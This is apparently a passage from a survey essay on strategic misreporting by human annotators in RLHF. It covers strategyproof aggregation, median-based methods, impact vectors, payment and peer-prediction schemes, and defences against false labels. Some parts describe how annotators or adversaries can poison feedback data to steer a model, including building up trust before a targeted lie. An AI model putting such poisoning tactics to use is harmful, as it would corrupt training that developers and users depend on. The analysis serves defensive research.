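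Random checks could therefore do harm in this setting, because they would reward people for reporting their biased signals uncorrected. But the strategic correction requires everyone to know how biased the signals are, and people who overrate an assistant's reliability usually don't know that they do. If they did know, the developer could ask them and correct the average directly.

Schoenebeck and Tao (2021), in *Wisdom of the Crowd Voting*, designed a procedure that does the correcting for the voters. It asks people to report their own signals and preferences and to predict what others will report. In the example, average predictions of the share with a danger signal lie between 60 and 80 per cent. An actual share of 80 per cent is higher than predicted, so the virus is dangerous, while a share of 60 per cent is lower than predicted, so it isn't. Honest reporting is an equilibrium that even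 groups have almost no reason to leave, but only if everyone knows what share of people always favour each option. Schoenebeck and Tao prove that no procedure can achieve this in general without that knowledge.

With more than two options, voters who all want the right answer can settle into an equilibrium that rules it out. Xia (2016), in *Quantitative Extensions of the Condorcet Jury Theorem with Strategic Agents*, proves that voting honestly is an equilibrium under plurality in a broad class of models, and that a large population then almost always finds the truth. But other equilibria are worse. In one example with four possible answers, people whose signal is the first or second answer all vote for the first, and the rest all vote for the fourth. Nobody gains by voting for the second or third, because neither can win, so the group never finds the truth when it is one of those two. Random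 dictatorship avoids this problem, but however many people vote, it is right only as often as one person acting alone.

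## Can one annotator steer a model trained on human feedback?

An annotator can influence a result in more ways than a voter can. She may answer hundreds of comparisons, and the reward model applies what it learns from them to prompts that nobody rated. Kleine Buening, Gan and colleagues (2025), in *Strategyproof Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, studied annotators who answer falsely to change how the finished model behaves.

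In the model, each person's utility is a weighted sum of d known features of a response, and the vector of weights has Euclidean norm at most B. Each of the n annotators compares t fixed pairs of responses. Annotators answer according to a Bradley-Terry model, using their own weights if they are honest and false weights of their choosing if they are not.

### How one person can outweigh a hundred

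Suppose one annotator cares only about detail and another only about warmth. Response a has 0.5 of each feature, and response b has 0.75 of detail and no warmth. If both annotators report honestly, response a has a total utility of 1 and response b has 0.75, so a developer who maximises total welfare picks a. If the first annotator pretends to dislike warmth as much as she likes detail, the apparent total for response a falls to 0.5 and the developer picks b. Her true utility rises from 0.5 to 0.75.

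A developer who tries to protect the worst-off person has the same problem. Suppose the second annotator gives half her weight to each feature. Response a is then worth 0.5 to both people, while b is worth 0.75 to the first and 0.375 to the second. MaxMin-RLHF, which maximises the utility of the worst-off annotator, picks a if both are honest. If the first annotator claims to dislike warmth, a appears worthless to her, so the method picks b.

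The damage can be much larger when most people have weak preferences. Kleine Buening and colleagues show this for a method by Huiying Zhong and colleagues that estimates each annotator's weights and maximises the sum of the estimated utilities. An example with 101 annotators and a maximum weight-vector length of 1 illustrates their construction. A hundred people give accuracy a weight of 0.01 each, one person gives humour a weight of 1, and nobody cares about bullet points.

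| Response | Accuracy | Humour | Bullet points | True total | Total if the last person lies |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| a | 0.99 | 0 | 0 | 0.99 | 0.99 |
| b | 0 | 0.10 | 0.995 | 0.10 | 0.995 |

The last person wants b for its slight humour, but b would lose if she reported her weights honestly. She therefore falsely reports a weight of 1 on bullet points and 0 on humour. Response b then wins, and about 90 per cent of the available welfare is lost. The loss can be made arbitrarily close to 100 per cent by reducing the humour in b.

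This works only because the other hundred people are almost indifferent. Each would choose the more accurate response 50.2 per cent of the time, while someone with a weight of 1 on bullet points would choose b 73 per cent of the time. If the hundred all gave accuracy a weight of 1, it would take about 100 liars to make b win.

The loss is also small per person. Kleine Buening and colleagues state it as nearly the largest utility that anyone can have, but their calculation sums utilities, while their definition of welfare averages them. Dividing by n gives a loss of about 0.009 per person in the example. This is consistent with the earlier limit on the harm from self-interested liars under score averaging. One annotator can therefore ruin the result in relative terms when the best option offers little, but the absolute effect shrinks as more people take part.

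### A ceiling of 1/n

Kleine Buening and colleagues prove that a strategyproof method, which makes honesty the best policy for annotators, may achieve only 1/n of the best available welfare, even with unlimited data.

If the method doesn't use chance, the proof is a direct application of the Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem. Each option gets its own feature, so people can rank the options in any order. A strategyproof method must then either obey a dictator or always choose from the same two options at most. Suppose the dictator's favourite is worth 1 to her and nothing to the other 99 people, while another option is worth almost 1 to everybody. Obeying her yields a total value of 1, when nearly 100 was possible. If the method can choose from only two options, both may be worthless to everyone.

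The proof for methods that use chance is incomplete because it covers lotteries over dictators and over rules limited to two options, but not other rules that depend on one person's ballot. In its main example, each person has a different favourite, and everyone ranks the same option, Z, a close second. Random dictatorship never picks Z, but choosing a random person and tossing a coin between their top two options is also strategyproof and picks Z half the time. This gives about half the best possible welfare, however many people there are.

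The argument holds for rules that use only rankings if the list of options is longer. Suppose each of 100 people ranks 999 private favourites just above Z. A strategyproof rule that treats options alike and draws one ballot can give Z, in thousandth place, at most a 0.1 per cent chance. The rule then achieves at most about 1.1 per cent of the best possible welfare, and this figure approaches 1/n for n people as the lists of favourites grow. The example needs almost 100,000 options for 100 people.

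The ceiling of 1/n applies to lotteries only when there are far more options than people, so it is consistent with the lottery that guarantees 0.37 × m^(−3/4) of the best welfare. With 10,000 options and a million people, that lottery guarantees 0.037 per cent, or 370 times 1/n. A developer choosing among ten policies that harm nobody can guarantee a tenth of the best welfare by picking one at random, whatever the number of annotators.

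The two results also scale utilities differently. The m^(−3/4) guarantee assumes that everyone's utilities run from 0 to 1. The linear model only limits the length of each person's weight vector, so utilities can be negative and some people can have far more at stake than others. The guarantee doesn't hold under those conditions.

### Taking the median of everyone's weights

Kleine Buening and colleagues propose a method that gives people little reason to lie if the available outcomes have a particular shape. They call it Pessimistic Median of MLEs, where an MLE, or maximum likelihood estimate, is the set of weights that makes a person's answers most probable. It has four steps:

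1. Estimate each annotator's weights from her own t comparisons.
2. Draw a confidence set around each estimate, containing all the weights that remain plausible given her answers. More answers make the set smaller.
3. Pick one set of weights from each annotator's confidence set and take the median separately for each feature. Repeating this for every possible choice gives the set of plausible medians.
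4. Score each policy by the lowest value it has under any plausible median, and adopt the policy with the highest score.

Each policy produces some average amount of every feature, and the set of achievable amounts is assumed to be a box, meaning that any combination within fixed limits is available. A developer can then set each feature without affecting the others. The best policy has as much as possible of each feature whose median weight is positive, and as little as possible of each feature whose median weight is negative.

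With precisely known weights, the method is therefore a majority vote on each feature. An annotator who likes a feature gains nothing by overstating her weight, because a larger positive number doesn't change the sign of the median. Reporting a negative weight could only make the model worse for her. The 1/n ceiling doesn't apply here because the outcomes in its proof don't form a box, since raising the chance of one option always lowers the chance of another.

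Real responses often involve such trade-offs, since a reply can't be both very short and very detailed. Suppose a developer must choose between a brief reply and a detailed one, and three annotators have these weights:

| Annotator | Weight on brevity | Weight on detail |
|---|---|---|
| First | 2 | 1 |
| Second | 0 | 2.5 |
| Third | 3 | 3.5 |
| Median | 2 | 2.5 |

The detailed reply wins and also has the higher total, 7 to 5. But the first annotator prefers the brief reply, and if she reports a weight of 5 on brevity, the median rises to 3 and the brief reply wins. Using the median does not protect against exaggeration when the developer has to compare one feature with another.

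### How much data the median needs

Even with a box, the method is only approximately strategyproof, because the developer has to estimate people's weights. An annotator who mildly likes a feature may have a confidence set that includes negative weights. Exaggerating moves the whole set above zero and makes the developer less likely to ignore her. With probability at least 1 − p, an annotator's gain from lying is at most a constant times

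κ × √((d + ln(n/p)) / t)

Here κ measures how poorly her comparisons cover the policies the developer might adopt. It has to account for every policy because a lie could lead to any of them. The gain shrinks as she answers more questions. The constant can be large, since it grows exponentially with the largest possible utility. If that utility is 5, one factor in the constant is about 150.

The welfare lost, compared with the best policy, is at most

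C₁ × √(d ln(n/p) / n) + C₂ × κ* × n × √((d + ln(n/p)) / t)

where C₁ and C₂ are constants and κ* measures how poorly the comparisons cover the best policy. Kleine Buening and colleagues argue that the same bound holds if annotators exaggerate in whatever way is always best for them, because such exaggeration keeps the sign of each weight.

The second term multiplies the estimation error by n. With 100 annotators and ten features, reducing this term to 0.1 takes about ten million answers from each person, ignoring constants and logarithms. But the factor n seems to be an artifact of the proof, because if no annotator's estimated weight on a feature is off by more than 0.1, the median can't be either. Without that factor, the same rough calculation gives about 1,000 answers per person.

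A more serious problem is that the first term does not vanish as n grows if preferences are skewed, although it is supposed to. The term represents the difference between the median and the mean, and total welfare depends on the mean. In the city with equal numbers of people like Ruth, Tom and Ines, the utility of direct answers minus that of referral is 6 for a third of the population and −2 for the rest. The median is −2 and the mean is about 0.67, however large the population is.

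The proof relies on a bound that makes values far from the mean unlikely, but the median can differ from the mean without any extreme values. The method needs the mean and median weight to have the same sign on every feature. A symmetric distribution of weights is enough to ensure this. This is essentially Pivato's condition for majority votes, applied to features instead of pairs of options.

### Voting on each comparison

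In *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment*, Wojtowicz, Doshi-Velez and colleagues (2026) also assume that utility is a weighted sum of features. They study how to combine people's weights and leave aside how to estimate them. Their model receives a series of queries, each with a prompt and two candidate responses, and chooses between the responses with Bradley-Terry probabilities.

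They summarise a model's behaviour by its impact vector:

impact = average over queries of (chance of choosing the first response − 1/2) × (features of the first response − features of the second)

This vector shows how much more or less of each feature people receive than they would if the model tossed a coin. A person's gain in welfare is the sum of her weights, each multiplied by the matching entry. If a model makes replies 0.3 more direct and 0.1 less brief than coin-tossing would, someone with a weight of 2 on directness and 1 on brevity gains 0.5.

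Welfare is a complicated function of a model's parameters but a simple sum of its impacts. With finitely many queries, the possible impacts form a convex shape with flat sides, so any mixture of two achievable impacts is also achievable. Wojtowicz and colleagues prove that exactly one set of parameters produces each impact inside this shape, ignoring features on which the queries never differ. A developer can therefore first decide how to divide the benefits and then find the model that divides them that way.

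A developer can remove the incentive to misreport by holding a separate vote on each query. The developer uses each person's reported weights to determine which of the two responses she prefers, ignoring how strongly she prefers it. The developer then combines the votes using any rule under which extra support for a response never makes the model less likely to choose it, such as majority vote. Since each vote affects only its own query, a person does best by always supporting the response she prefers, and reporting her true weights does exactly that.

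Random dictatorship is another such rule. The developer could train one model per person and pick one at random, or answer each query as a randomly chosen person would. Wojtowicz and colleagues show that neither is necessary, because a single model can give each person the same expected welfare as the lottery would. This model compromises by varying its responses so that its average impact matches the lottery's, though its response probabilities on each query may differ. If the lottery's average impact lies on the edge of the possible impacts, a single model can come as close to it as desired.

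### What random dictatorship costs

In the worst case, random dictatorship loses essentially all of the available gain, and it can do worse than tossing a coin. In the earlier example, 60 per cent of people prefer A to B by 1 point and 40 per cent prefer B to A by 3. Always choosing B yields an average of 1.2 points per person, tossing a coin yields 0.9, and random dictatorship yields only 0.84 because it chooses A 60 per cent of the time.

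Wojtowicz and colleagues prove that the ratio of the best possible gain to the gain from random dictatorship has no upper limit, whatever fixed chance each person has of being drawn. The proof uses people whose strong preferences almost cancel out, leaving only a slight shared preference. The best possible gain is then tiny, so an unlimited ratio doesn't imply a large loss in points.

They measured the actual loss on four sets of human choices, fitting weights to each person's own answers. The percentages in the last column are shares of the best possible gain over coin-tossing.

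| Choices about | Features | Accuracy of fitted weights on new choices | Average size of the majority | Loss under random dictatorship |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kidney allocation | 5 | 87.8% | 83% | 15.7% |
| Chatbot responses | 15 | 74.5% | 80% | 26.0% |
| Food donations | 7 | 79.5% | 76% | 31.0% |
| Self-driving car accidents | 20 | 60.1% | about 70% | 41.8% |

The chatbot data come from the Community Alignment dataset and cover 2,387 annotators, while the food data cover only 19 people. Losses were smaller where people agreed more, partly because random dictatorship follows the minority less often when the minority is small.

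Much of the loss may come from using a lottery at all. If everyone had the same stakes and every query split 80–20, random dictatorship would lose 40 per cent of the possible gain, while a majority vote on each query would lose nothing. Both rules are strategyproof. The experiments didn't test majority voting, so they don't show how much welfare the best of these rules would lose.

The figures also depend on the fitted weights. The accident data have 20 features but only about 69 choices per person, and the fitted weights predicted new choices only slightly better than guessing. Estimation errors make people seem to disagree more than they do, which could inflate the loss. The measurements, like the distortion bounds, treat a person who answers more consistently as having more at stake.

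### When pooled feedback rewards honesty

Wojtowicz and colleagues also analyse ordinary RLHF, which pools everyone's comparisons. They prove that if the training queries match the ones the model will face, the trained model has the same impact as a lottery that answers each query by drawing one of that query's annotators and copying her choice. If annotators always choose the response they prefer, this lottery is one of the strategyproof rules for voting on each query. It is random dictatorship if each annotator's share of the answers is the same on every query.

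An annotator's influence on a query is then her share of the answers to it. The Community Alignment dataset has over 200,000 comparisons from more than 3,000 people, so a typical annotator supplies about 0.03 per cent of them. She may still supply most of the comparisons on a rare topic, and her answers will then largely determine the model's behaviour on that topic. Strategyproofness removes her reason to lie about her preferences but does not limit this influence.

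This result seems to conflict with an earlier one. Siththaranjan and colleagues showed that pooled RLHF amounts to a Borda count and warned that it gives annotators a reason to misreport. An and Du (2026) repeat this warning in *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice*. Whether RLHF shares Borda's vulnerability to misreporting depends on what the developer does with the learned rewards.

In the earlier example, 45 people value A, B and C at 1, 0.8 and 0, and 55 value them at 0, 0.6 and 1. Everyone compares all three pairs without error, and each response can have any reward. Then 11 of A's supporters start choosing B over A.

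| | Everyone is honest | 11 of A's supporters lie |
|---|---|---|
| Share of comparisons won by A, B and C | 45%, 50%, 55% | 39.5%, 55.5%, 55% |
| Model chooses within random pairs: share of replies that are A, B and C | 30%, 33.3%, 36.7% | 26.3%, 37%, 36.7% |
| Utility to an A supporter | 0.567 | 0.559 |
| Developer always uses the response with the highest reward | C | B |
| Utility to an A supporter | 0 | 0.8 |

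The lie hurts A's supporters when the model keeps choosing within random pairs, as Wojtowicz and colleagues assume, because each false answer replaces some A replies with B replies, which they like less. If the developer instead always uses the response with the highest reward, the same lie helps them. A can't win anyway, so they lose nothing by lowering its score to help B. RLHF approaches this second case when the penalty for moving away from the starting model is weak.

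The training queries also have to match the choices the deployed model makes. If the deployed model only ever chose between B and C, A's supporters would lose nothing by choosing B over A in training, and the higher reward for B would help it against C.

Annotators can also gain by misreporting when their choices are inconsistent. Suppose an annotator would honestly choose her preferred response 70 per cent of the time. If she chooses it every time instead, the model will produce it slightly more often. Wojtowicz and colleagues prove that an annotator whose answers follow the Bradley-Terry model always gains by overstating her preferences, and gains more the more she overstates them. But she never gains by choosing the response she likes less.

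If everybody does this, the comparisons no longer show how strongly people feel. In the city of people like Ruth, Tom and Ines, direct answers would lose their narrow lead at β = 4, even though nobody misstated which policy they prefer.

The different findings can therefore all be true:

| Finding | What annotators can misreport | What the developer does with the answers | Does lying pay? |
|---|---|---|---|
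| Kleine Buening and colleagues | Weights, including their size | Picks the policy with the highest total estimated utility | Yes |
| Siththaranjan and colleagues | Which response they prefer | Favours the response with the highest reward | Yes |
| Wojtowicz and colleagues, consistent answers | Which response they prefer | Lets the model choose within the same pairs | No |
| Wojtowicz and colleagues, inconsistent answers | How strongly they prefer it | Lets the model choose within the same pairs | Yes, by exaggerating |

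### Paying annotators to be honest

Payments can also discourage lying. In 2024, Haoran Sun and colleagues proposed a payment scheme for fine-tuning a language model with several reward models. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning for Economics* (Rawat, 2026) describes it as an extension of the Vickrey–Clarke–Groves rule. Such a scheme assumes that people can state their utilities in money and are willing to pay. That may be reasonable for a few companies that train a model together, but it is much less so for annotators who expect to be paid for their work.

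Rawat also discusses peer prediction, which pays people based on how their answers relate to other people's when no one can check the truth. This method requires people's answers to be informative about one another. An annotator who wants to change a model's behavior may also care more about doing so than about a small payment.

Hao and Duan (2026), in *Truthful Online Preference Aggregation for LLM Fine-Tuning in Mobile Crowdsourcing*, reward accuracy with future influence instead of money. Their scheme is for questions with answers that the developer can check later, such as whether a road was congested. In each round, workers report the probability that one of two responses is correct, and the developer averages the reports using a weight for each worker. After learning the right answers, it updates the weights:

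new weight = old weight × (1 − α × average squared error)

where α controls how quickly inaccurate workers lose influence.

Under squared error, a worker does best by reporting what she believes. If she thinks there is a 60 per cent chance of congestion, reporting 0.6 gives an expected squared error of 0.24, while reporting 1 gives 0.4. Other ways of rewarding accuracy can encourage lying. Hao and Duan give the example of a rule that awards a weight of 1 for an error of up to 0.2, a weight of 0.5 for a larger error of up to 0.5, and nothing otherwise. Under this rule, the same worker doubles her expected weight, from 0.3 to 0.6, by reporting 0.8 instead of 0.6.

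Over time, the scheme does nearly as well as relying only on the worker who turns out to be the most accurate. With 50 workers, its average squared error exceeds that worker's by at most 0.13 over 1,000 rounds and 0.013 over 100,000, and the actual gap may be much smaller. In one of Hao and Duan's examples, a round takes a week, so 1,000 rounds would take 19 years.

The proof of honesty assumes that workers care only about their own expected weight. Someone who wants to steer the model could answer accurately for months to build up influence, then lie about one important question. The scheme also gives most of the influence to whoever is most accurate, which makes sense for traffic reports but not for preferences. Ruth and Tom disagree about what they want from an assistant, and no later observation could show that either was wrong.

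### Limiting the damage from false labels

A developer can also accept that some labels will be false and try to limit their effect. Kleine Buening and colleagues describe several methods of this kind. Debmalya Mandal and colleagues assume that an adversary has tampered with a fixed share of the data, possibly changing the responses as well as the labels. Alexander Bukharin and colleagues, and Jie Cheng and colleagues, consider only reversed labels.

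These methods need no assumption about why a label is false, so they apply whether annotators lie out of malice or self-interest. But they don't discourage lying, and they depend on the share of false labels staying small. If exaggerating benefits annotators, most of them may have a reason to do it.

Methods that limit the effect of a small share of labels can't distinguish a liar from an honest person with unusual needs. If a method guarantees that changing any 1 per cent of the labels has almost no effect, then honest people who supply 1 per cent of the labels can have almost no effect either, even if they have a great deal at stake.

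Cai and Li (2025), in *Users as Annotators*, try to identify unreliable people instead. They show users pairs of responses, one from a stronger language model and one from a weaker one. Attentive users should choose the stronger model's response more often, while careless users choose at random. The developer estimates how attentive each user is from these choices and discards the labels of those who score poorly.

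The method needs a fair amount of data from each user. If attentive people prefer the stronger model 60 per cent of the time, someone who chooses at random will differ from them by 10 percentage points on average, which is only about two standard errors after 100 comparisons. The method also assumes that unreliable users are careless. Someone who lies about one topic but chooses the stronger model's response on most others would pass as attentive. An honest user who likes the weaker model's style would look careless and lose influence.
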